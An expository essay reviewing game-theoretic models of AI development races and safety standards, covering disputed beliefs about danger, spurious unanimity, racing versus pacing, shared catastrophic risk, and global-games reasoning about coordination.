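For X to be willing to adopt, adoption by both parties must also remove the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the catastrophic loss enters every player's payoff, no matter who deploys first. In this model the loss cancels out of the decision, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody.

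Conitzer gives both players the same r. Two models of races between states similarly assume that the states agree about the cost of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) both find that a large enough cost can make mutual restraint stable, and both leave differing beliefs to future work. So none of these models covers a pair like X and Y, whose disagreement about the danger is the only reason one would keep an agreement and the other would break it.

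### In whose interest?

The claim that a safety standard is in everyone's common interest can mean two things. The first is that each party expects to do better with the standard, by its own estimate of the danger. X and Y meet this condition because both put the probability of danger above 0.1. The second is that each party would in fact do better with the standard, given the truth about the danger. If the next generation is dangerous, joint adoption leaves each of them 9 better off than joint skipping, and if it is harmless, 1 worse off. Their actual interests therefore align in either case.

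The parties' own estimates determine their behavior. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay arguing that the AI race will stay a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can win it, notes that claims about the prize "don’t have to be true to drive the game". The same holds for claims about danger. Suppose Y's probability were only 0.05. X could sincerely tell Y that joint adoption would save Y 5, the saving at X's probability of 0.6, but Y would calculate a loss of 0.5 and decline. If the danger turned out to be real, the standard might in hindsight seem to have been in Y's interest all along, but that would not have helped anyone negotiate with Y.

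The parties can also be unanimous and wrong because each has seen only part of the evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example with balls drawn from an urn that also applies to AI. Suppose a training flaw is rare, and two labs have each privately found it in their own models. Each lab assumes the other probably doesn't have the flaw, so each reports that probably just one of the two has it. A regulator who hears both reports can tell that both labs have it, because a lab without the flaw would have said "probably neither". The regulator would therefore be wrong to adopt the labs' shared opinion that just one of them has the flaw.

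### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Mongin mainly criticizes the Pareto principle, a basic idea in welfare economics. It holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argues that the principle carries no weight in cases of *spurious unanimity*, where people prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other.

In Mongin's main example, a poor country with an old way of life considers a bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbor. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that they will replace the old ways, and they are glad. The others treasure the old ways and expect the neighbor's businesses to take no interest in the country, so they think the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organization is willing to pay for it, but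 Mongin thinks the organization should not treat this unanimity as a reason to do so. The two groups agree on the bridge because their disagreement about what will happen offsets their disagreement about what would be good.

A safety standard that requires an outside audit before every release could win support in the same way. A worried government expects the audits to hold up most releases, which is what it wants. A developer expects nearly every model to pass quickly and to sell better with a certificate. Suppose the government gains 1 if releases slow down and loses 1 if they speed up, and the developer's payoffs are the reverse. If each thinks the result it wants has a probability of 0.8, each expects to gain 0.6, so both sign. But whatever happens, one party's gain will equal the other's loss. The $100 ticket that Y could sell to X for $40 is the same kind of deal.

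Mongin asks whether an outsider should endorse such an agreement, not how long it would last. It probably wouldn't last long, because after a year of audits either the government or the developer will have learned that the standard works against it and will want to leave or rewrite the rules. Until then, the agreement may still do some good, such as by getting auditors hired and models tested.

X and Y's agreement would be sturdier because both want the standard for the same reason, to avoid the loss of 10. If they settled on any single probability between 0.2 and 0.6, both would still want it. A clean test could end their agreement by lowering Y's estimate of the danger below 0.1. But both would still support the standard if the danger were proven, whereas the audit agreement loses a supporter whichever way the facts turn out.

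Negotiators could therefore ask whether the signatories would still agree if they all knew the truth. X and Y would, but the government and the developer would not. This test is close to what Mongin calls the *ex post* school of welfare economics, which disregards unanimity while people's probabilities differ and respects it once the uncertainty is gone. Mongin thinks it does not go far enough, because people can support even a certain outcome for opposite reasons.

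Parties can also be spuriously unanimous in rejecting a standard. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Two AI companies might likewise turn down a standard because each expects to win a race, though at most one of them can be right.

### Do AI's leaders already share the fear?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that coordinating to hold back dangerous AI is extremely hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. They are also very rich, powerful and capable. If they talked and decided that they all wanted to pause, Grace doubts that they would fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to verify and police the pause. Those people include the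 leader of China, and Grace questions whether he would refuse to talk, or whether the four have nothing he wants.

In X and Y's terms, Grace describes a group whose members are all above 0.3 and lack only assurance about one another. The post is mostly questions, and it rightly puts the burden of explanation on people who invoke "arms race" dynamics without naming an obstacle. But the argument holds only if the leaders are worried enough, mean what they say, fear the same thing, and can act on that fear.

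The AI company leaders' public estimates leave some doubt about whether they are worried enough for the race to be a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates how likely loss of control must be for that to hold. If losing control is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1, 10% when k is 9, and 1% when k is 99. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, while Altman has said only that the figure is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". The post concludes that cooperation should be possible given the leaders' own beliefs.

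This depends heavily on k. With X and Y's payoffs, a party at 10% is only on the verge of wanting the standard, and it would take a penalty of 2 to hold it there. A reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks this way values winning very highly, which lowers k and raises the threshold.

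Whether the leaders mean what they say is harder to establish. A LessWrong commenter on Grace's post *An easy coordination problem?* suggested that their professed belief is cynical opportunism or deep confusion, and that investors who hear about world-destroying technology just conclude that the company is building something powerful. Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to market a product by how much damage it can do, and thinks many employees who raise the alarm are sincere. David Krueger, an AI researcher, said in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca that the CEOs may sometimes exaggerate, but that the idea of a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since people in the field had these concerns decades ago.

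Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes people who call the technology potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. They may be hypocrites, or they may be in the same position as X, which gives danger a probability of 0.6 but skips anyway because it expects Y to skip.

Giving something up for safety is better evidence, because a leader who did not believe in the danger would have less reason to do it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps make it hard to believe that Anthropic's concern is purely for show. But the delays are short, and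 better security protects a valuable asset as well as the public, so they don't show that Anthropic would keep to a much more demanding standard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, advocates limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This position is consistent with a wide range of beliefs about the danger.

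The weakest premise may be that the leaders fear the same thing. Another commenter on Grace's post imagines that Anthropic considers alignment fairly easy with its own methods but is almost certain that a superintelligence built by xAI would be misaligned. Anthropic might then want to beat xAI even at considerable risk. In the payoff table, suppose a leader puts the probability of danger at 0.5 if a rival skips the standard, but at only 0.1 if only the leader's own company skips it. This leader can honestly warn the public of a 50% risk. But skipping alone has an expected payoff of 2 − 1 = 1, compared with −1 for joint adoption, so the leader would break the agreement. If every leader reasons this way, they all say that AI is dangerous while thinking mainly of the AI their rivals would build.

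Even leaders who share the fear may be unable to act on it. One commenter argues that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have "borrowed" power, which they might lose if their companies stopped making progress, and that Musk depends on investors who expect growth. This is a real obstacle, but it might be smaller if all the companies slowed down together, since investors would then have no faster competitor to turn to. Krueger believes the CEOs are desperate for something to step in and defuse the race but generally don't think it is possible. If so, each CEO may be an X who thinks the others are Ys.

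## Races between AI developers

X and Y each make one choice, but real developers keep choosing how fast to go while watching their rivals. Formal models of AI races add speed and time. In some of these models, a greater fear of disaster slows the race. In others it makes no difference, and under one assumption it makes the more frightened developer speed up. The effect depends mostly on whether slowing down can remove the danger and on whose AI each developer fears.

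The literature began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, teams compete to build AI first and can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. As Abraham and colleagues summarize it, the paper examines how the chance of disaster depends on the teams' research capability, the enmity between them and what they know. Each team decides only once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival that has slowed, as teams can in some later models.

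### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximizing firms would keep AI development at a safe pace without government enforcement. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a rate called the *hazard*, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Pacing* means keeping the more capable firm level with the threshold, so that its capability grows at rate g.

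Until a disaster, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β. If both firms advance together, each firm's profits grow by α − β per unit. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace their development if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

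Since the hazard can change during a race, they condense it into one number. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold exactly as valuable as it actually is. If R is that value divided by the firm's current profit rate, and r is the rate at which firms discount the future, then

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. In an *equilibrium*, each firm's plan is its best response to the other's.

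| Effective hazard | Which plan can be an equilibrium? | Example: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1.0 |

When both firms race, they advance at speed 1 instead of g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). This gain is the lower cutoff. If the effective hazard is smaller, the extra growth is worth the risk. A firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold can secure at least the value of joint racing whatever the rival does, so no threat or promise from the rival can keep it pacing forever.

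The upper cutoff is the profit growth, (1 − g)α, that a leading firm loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. This loss is larger than under joint pacing, where the rival slows down too. When the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader slows down for a while even though its rival does not.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something close to an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead and level with the threshold. If its rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. Slowing down is only 1.5% worse, but that is enough to make the leader race, and a permanent race eventually ends in disaster. If the rival would instead start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

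The firms also have to start the pause early enough. Capabilities above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so if safety has fallen too far behind, waiting for it to catch up is no longer worthwhile. With the example's parameters (r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9), the paper's formulas imply that two tied firms stop being willing to wait once the frontier is about 0.06 units above the threshold, a figure not given in the paper. Racing firms would open that gap in about an eighth of the time they take to gain one unit of capability.

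A higher hazard, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favor pacing. Patient firms give more weight to the later part of a race, when the hazard may be much higher. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also means that a pacing firm gives up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first under their assumptions about risk. Better safety research therefore makes coordination easier, but firms may still need to coordinate, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed.

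### When the firms disagree about the hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the same hazard, so applying the model's cutoffs to X and Y is an extrapolation. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that whether a moratorium is rational would depend partly on how the sides' beliefs about the harm from a misaligned superintelligence differ, and on what each side can find out about the other's beliefs.

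Suppose that above the threshold disaster strikes at a rate of 1.5 if the next generation is dangerous, and never if it is harmless. Each party averages the value of racing over these two cases, using its own probabilities, and converts the average into an effective hazard. With the parameters above, this gives:

| Evidence | X's effective hazard | Y's effective hazard | Can joint pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
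| Before the test | 0.69 (racing or pacing) | 0.19 (only racing) | No |
| After an alarm | 1.16 (only pacing) | 0.55 (racing or pacing) | Yes |
| After a clean result | 0.26 (only racing) | 0.05 (only racing) | No |

Before the test, Y prefers both parties racing to both pacing, so X can't restrain Y by threatening to race. Since Y will race anyway, X does better to race too. The less worried party therefore determines the outcome, as it did in the one-round game.

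X would not achieve much more by being more worried. Suppose X's effective hazard were 1.16 while Y's was still 0.19. If X were ahead, it would slow down, which would lower the risk for as long as its lead lasted. But once Y had caught up and kept racing, Y's models would be the frontier, and further restraint would cost X profits without lowering the risk.

Y might agree to pace without changing its mind about the danger, if it lost less by doing so. Y's estimate of 0.19 is above the lower cutoff once g exceeds about 0.81, whereas g is 0.5 in the example. Safety research would have to speed up a lot to raise g that far. That might still be easier than persuading Y, given how little eight weeks of debate changed the two groups' views in the 2023 forecasting study.

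Two firms could also agree about the hazard but disagree about where the threshold is. A firm that thinks safety is still ahead of capability will race until it reaches the threshold, as the pacing plan requires. A rival that thinks they reached it last year will see this racing as a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever after any departure from the plan. If real firms did this, a disagreement about the threshold could set off a permanent race between two firms that both wanted to pace. A shared safety standard might prevent this by specifying how to measure the threshold, even if it changed nobody's estimate of the danger.

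### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of disaster helps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper by David Tan that was revised in 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion, at least for the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, L the loss from a catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

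- for the first to deploy, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)L − I
- for the other player, SπV − (1 − π)L

A player deploys when leading has a higher payoff than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)L, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition reduces to V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI has an even chance of being safe, I is 10, and L is 100. Each player will deploy first once V passes 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If L were 200, the region would extend to 220, and the players would still deploy at 20. Waiting in the AGI race doesn't protect anyone from a rival's mistake. Nuclear deterrence works differently, in Tan's account, because a country that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace and avoids the loss.

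Abraham and colleagues at RAND also model a catastrophe that hits both players, but they get a different result. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 3. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 3, and in a coordination game when c is above 3. In the coordination game, joint restraint is stable once reached.

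The two models differ in whether both sides can avoid the danger by holding back. In the RAND model, neither country suffers c if both stay at baseline. Tan's players choose between deploying now and letting the rival deploy now, and the catastrophe is equally likely either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model when a rival is certain to accelerate, although it isn't described that way there. Both of a country's options then include c, so the size of c doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in X and Y's table once the other party skips.

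Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is already underway and the opponent accelerates by default. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms may already be racing when they begin to pace. But those firms can see when a rival slows down and respond to it, and the firm in second place still earns profits. In Tan's model, AGI also becomes safer the longer safety research continues, so a joint delay would reduce the danger, but the players have no way to choose one together.

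This affects how useful it is to convince a developer of the danger. A better-informed Y may become a willing partner if developers can restrain themselves jointly. Otherwise, Y may come to agree completely with X and still deploy at the same moment as before. Tan's remedies therefore change the payoffs instead of the beliefs. A penalty that only the first to deploy pays would not cancel out, but it would have to be twice L to produce the socially best decision, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin. Sharing the prize also works in theory. In the example above, the second-place player would need about 45% of it.

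Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. When countries commit to one strategy until then, joint restraint is stable if

(odds that AGI arrives this round) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

is less than the interim return from joint baseline development minus the interim return from accelerating alone. The countries share one estimate of c, but the formula suggests what would happen if they didn't. For a country that thinks c is large, the bracket is negative, and expecting AGI soon makes it more willing to hold back. For a country that thinks c is small, the bracket is positive, and expecting AGI soon makes it less willing. So if X and Y both became convinced that AGI was near, they could find it harder to agree on a standard than when they both thought it was far off.

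### Developers who each think they are safer

Tan's first model gives both players the same probability of deploying safely. A second version lets each believe that its own methods are better than its rival's. The gain from leading, when the winner takes everything, becomes

π(self) × V − I + L × [π(self) − π(rival)].

Tan calls the last term the *savior premium*. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a worse one gives the player more reason to deploy first. With the earlier numbers, a developer that gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50% has a premium of 10. This exactly covers the cost of deployment, so the developer will deploy first for any prize above zero. With L at 200, it would deploy even an AGI that it expected to lose money on, just to keep the rival from going first.

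Tan thinks this already happens, and cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have each justified moving fast by claiming they would handle AI more safely than their rivals. Their statements show that leaders make this argument, but not how much it influences their decisions, since a company that simply wanted to win would have reason to say the same.

The model also makes Tan pessimistic about "warning shots", limited disasters that many people expect to make the parties more cautious. Such an event might raise everybody's estimate of L, which changes nothing in the first model and speeds up the race when there is a savior premium. The alarm in X and Y's test had a much better effect because it raised Y's estimate of a danger that joint adoption would remove. A warning shot probably helps if the frightened parties have an agreement to join, and could do harm if they don't.

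The premium depends on the difference between the two safety estimates, not on their level. A standard with credible outside checks could therefore shrink the premium by giving each developer reason to think its rival is about as careful as it is. That would remove a motive for rushing even if the parties still disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Tan does not draw this conclusion, and in his basic model the players would still race for the prize.

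### Subsidizing the more cautious developer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is unusual in modeling disagreement directly. Players buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. They may disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power produces. A player who wrongly thinks that safety takes little computing power will devote too little to it. Each player knows exactly what the other believes, so any disagreement between them is a very pure case of disputed priors.

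A government that wants a safer race might subsidize computing power for the more cautious player. In one example, the cautious player estimates the danger correctly, the other is overconfident, and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. If the overconfident player's estimate is far off, helping the cautious player is the safer policy. When their estimates are closer, the same subsidy can do more good if it goes to the overconfident player, and helping a slightly more cautious player often makes the race more dangerous than giving no subsidy. The result for large disagreements fails if any competitor's AI, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster.

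The reason is easiest to see in a variant where the players disagree about how bad a disaster would be. The less worried player reacts more strongly to competition. If the worried player gets a subsidy, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the worried player may not be able to make up for the loss. If the less worried player gets the subsidy, it faces less pressure and spends more on safety, and the worried player cuts back less than its rival would have in the same position.

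A very large subsidy to one developer avoids the problem. If that developer gets so far ahead that nobody can compete, it can be careful, and the government can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as it likes. The government would then be choosing a monopolist, and the subsidy works only if the winner gains nothing from being faster once it has no competition.

The authors checked these results numerically, by solving the model for many combinations of parameters and confirming that each claim held for all of them, which is weaker than a proof. They do not model a common safety standard, but the mechanism suggests that one would have an advantage over a subsidy for the careful player. The other player can respond to a subsidy by cutting corners, which a binding minimum for both would prevent.

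### What developers can see of each other

All the arguments for pacing assume that rivals will notice a firm that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also study the case where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, which happens after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead it can keep.

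Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, as before. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Their formula gives a sense of the sizes involved. Take the parameters used above and measure time by how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a constant hazard of 0.6, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 0.09, and with a hazard of 0.9 it is about 0.61. (These two figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.)

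The less a firm worries about the danger, the shorter the delay in detection needed to tempt it to cheat. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, inspections that would keep the first honest may come far too late to deter the second. Parties who disagree about the danger should expect to need closer monitoring than parties who share the higher estimate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by having outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the companies.

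*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If news about a rival is very unreliable, one firm may not learn that the other has stopped in time to stop too. Racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by stopping alone. This never happens when both firms are rational, know this about each other, and observe each other perfectly. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

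Transparency can also backfire. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, finds that revealing capabilities reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. Tan describes a similar exception. Reliable monitoring calms a race while everybody can see that nobody is close to AGI, because the leader can weigh benefits and drawbacks without fear of being overtaken. But a player that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system as a last resort. Monitoring seems most useful when it starts well before the end of a race and when coming second is bearable.

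### How people play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) used an online game to test whether people behave as theory predicts rational players would. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, which was split in a tie. A company that won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often it had chosen Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

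The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, even though two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 units each at 60% and about 7 at 90%, compared with 59 for two who always choose Safe. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was more common at 10% than at the two higher levels, but the researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.

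The rival's last move mattered more. In the main analysis, participants had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if they had just seen their opponent do so. A different statistical model, planned in advance for another question, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After participants had played Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared or reversed. These findings are all exploratory, and because each move depends on everything before it, they do not establish causes.

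The experiment suggests that showing a developer that a rival is being careful may have more effect than raising its estimate of the danger from high to very high. It does not test the main dispute between Tan and RAND, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The instructions also told both players the maximum risk, so they had nothing to disagree about. The stakes were small, and the participants were online volunteers, who may not behave like chief executives with boards and shareholders.

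Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% to 83%. The opponent's previous move was again the best predictor of what people did, though this came from a new analysis of the same data, not a second experiment. The models had no common pattern. In a separate check, a small model recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the current state of the game only 37% of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore not yet a good substitute for experiments with people.

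## What each party thinks the other believes

A single alarm would put both X and Y in an assurance game, with X at 0.86 and Y at 0.50. But each would still skip the standard if it expected the other to skip, so X also has to think that Y is worried, Y has to think that X thinks so, and so on. A belief about what another party believes is a *second-order belief*. Two parties who agree completely about the danger can still fail to adopt a standard because of their second-order beliefs.

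### How much confidence adoption takes

In X and Y's payoff table, adopting instead of skipping gains a party 10p − 3 if the other adopts and costs it 2 if the other skips. Adopting is therefore worthwhile only if the party gives the other's adoption a probability above

2 / (10p − 1).

| The party's probability of danger | How likely the other must be to adopt |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
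| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 |

Even a party that is certain of the danger will skip if it thinks the other has less than a 22% chance of adopting.

Yildiz's lecture notes, *Global Games*, define a choice in a symmetric two-choice game as *risk-dominant* if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. If X and Y share an estimate of the danger, adoption is risk-dominant when that estimate is above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, joint adoption is still self-enforcing and better for both than joint skipping, but skipping is the better choice for a party that has no idea what the other will do.

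When the parties' estimates differ, joint adoption is risk-dominant if the two probabilities they require add up to less than 1. After one alarm, X, which is more worried, requires 0.26 and Y requires 0.50. These add up to 0.76, so joint adoption is risk-dominant even though Y is more hesitant.

### What a little private information does

An assurance game has two stable outcomes, and standard theory doesn't predict which one the parties will reach. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found that a small amount of private information can determine the outcome. In a *global game*, the parties don't know the payoffs exactly, and each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of them.

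Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the argument with a simple example. Skipping pays 0, joint adoption pays each party θ, and a party that adopts alone gets θ − 1. X and Y's payoffs fit this form after rescaling, with θ equal to 1 minus the required probability in the table above. A danger of 0.5 gives a θ of 0.5, and a danger of 0.6 gives 0.6. (Other values don't match so neatly.)

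If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both outcomes are possible. Now suppose each party sees only θ plus a small random error. A party with a reading below 0 skips because it expects to lose by adopting, whatever the other does. A party with a reading just above 0 knows the other's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is close to an even chance that the other will skip. With θ that small, adopting is worthwhile only if the other is nearly certain to adopt, so this party skips too. That extends the range of readings at which everyone skips, and the same reasoning applies to a party just above the new edge. The range keeps growing until it reaches 0.5, where an even chance that the other adopts is enough to make adopting worthwhile.

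A similar chain of reasoning starts from high readings. A party with a reading above 1 adopts even if it expects to be alone. A party just below 1 sees an even chance that the other will adopt, so it adopts too, and so on down to 0.5. The parties therefore adopt when their readings are above 0.5 and skip when they are below, which is the risk-dominant choice in both cases. This holds however small the errors in their readings are. Morris and Shin say that a "grain of doubt" about the other party has large consequences.

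X and Y's situation is somewhat worse than this. The chain from the top can't start, because it needs a party that would adopt alone, and in their table a lone adopter always loses 2. The chain from the bottom still rules out joint adoption when the danger is below 0.5. Above 0.5, joint adoption is possible but not guaranteed.

A law could supply the missing starting point by setting a penalty of more than 2 for skipping, but only when the danger was above 0.9. Parties with readings above 0.9 would then adopt whatever the others did. Parties with readings just below 0.9 would expect this and adopt too, and the same reasoning would repeat at lower readings down to 0.5. The penalty would therefore affect behavior even at levels of danger where it didn't apply. Carlsson and van Damme don't consider such a law. It would work this way only if the parties followed a long chain of reasoning and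 trusted each other to follow it too.

### When each thinks the other is less worried

The argument depends on each party believing there is a 50% chance that the other's reading is higher than its own. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008) drop that assumption in *Investor Sentiments*. They let each party have its own prior about the errors in the two readings, and define q as the probability a party gives to the other's reading being higher.

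Adopting pays θ minus the probability that the other skips. Consider a party whose reading x is exactly at the cutoff between skipping and adopting. It expects θ to equal x. The other party skips if its reading is lower, which has a probability of 1 − q. The party at the cutoff must be indifferent, so x − (1 − q) = 0, and the cutoff is 1 − q. A party therefore adopts if

x + q > 1

and skips if the sum is below 1.

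If the parties share a common prior and are in symmetric positions, q, the chance each gives the other of having the higher reading, must be 1/2. If Y gave X a 0.3 chance, X would have to agree and so give Y a 0.7 chance, and the two would no longer have the same q. With disputed priors, each can give the other a 0.3 chance.

Suppose X and Y both put the danger at 0.6, so θ is 0.6, and their readings are almost exact. If q is 0.5, the sum is 1.1 and both adopt. If q is 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and both skip, although they agree about the danger and would both be better off adopting. At that q, they would adopt only if the danger were above about 0.77.

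Izmalkov and Yildiz call the party with the higher reading "more optimistic", because in their main example a high θ means a good investment. For a safety standard, θ rises with the danger, so the "more optimistic" party is the one more worried about AI, and q is the probability a party assigns to the other being more worried than itself. A developer that thinks it is responsible and its rivals are reckless has a low q. Leaders who justify moving fast by saying they are more careful than others seem to see themselves this way. If every developer does, a standard could fail even though all of them are worried enough to want it.

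q can be low even if neither party thinks the other is biased. Suppose each party thinks that its own reading is practically exact and that the other's is 0.003 too low with probability 0.7 and 0.007 too high with probability 0.3. The other's error then averages zero, but q is still 0.3.

Where a party does suspect a bias, better measurement can make the problem worse. Suppose each thinks that the other reads the danger 0.01 too low, and that both readings also have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then q is about 0.36, and they adopt if the danger is above 0.65. If a better test cuts the standard deviation to 0.005, the same suspicion brings q down to about 0.08, and no level of danger would be enough for X and Y to adopt. The random errors had been hiding the suspected bias. (These numbers are only an illustration, but Izmalkov and Yildiz derive the general effect.)

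With many parties, each must judge whether *enough* others are more worried. Suppose a standard works only if 80% of developers join, and those who join bear a loss whether or not it works. Under a common prior, a borderline developer sees a 20% chance that enough others are more worried than it is, so the benefit must be five times the loss to justify joining. If half the developers were enough, the benefit would only have to be twice the loss. Disputed priors can raise or lower these figures.

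The result depends on weaker assumptions than much of the theory of games without a common prior. It relies only on repeatedly eliminating choices that no reasonable belief could justify, and doesn't assume that the parties have learned to predict each other's strategies. In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz extend it to a wide range of information structures. They find that a unique choice survives whenever the parties are nearly certain of one another's *rank beliefs*, which are the general form of q, and nearly certain that the others are too, and so on. The theory doesn't explain where q comes from, but a mediator could at least ask each side how likely it thinks the other is to be the more worried of the two.

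### How an unlikely skipper can unravel an agreement

A party may also see a small chance that the other's payoffs are not what they seem. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium *robust* if there is still an equilibrium with nearly the same behavior whenever this chance is small enough, however the parties' information is arranged. They assume a common prior. They find that almost every game with two players and two choices each has exactly one robust equilibrium, and that in an assurance game it is the risk-dominant one. If X and Y had a common prior and both put the danger at 0.6, joint adoption would be robust.

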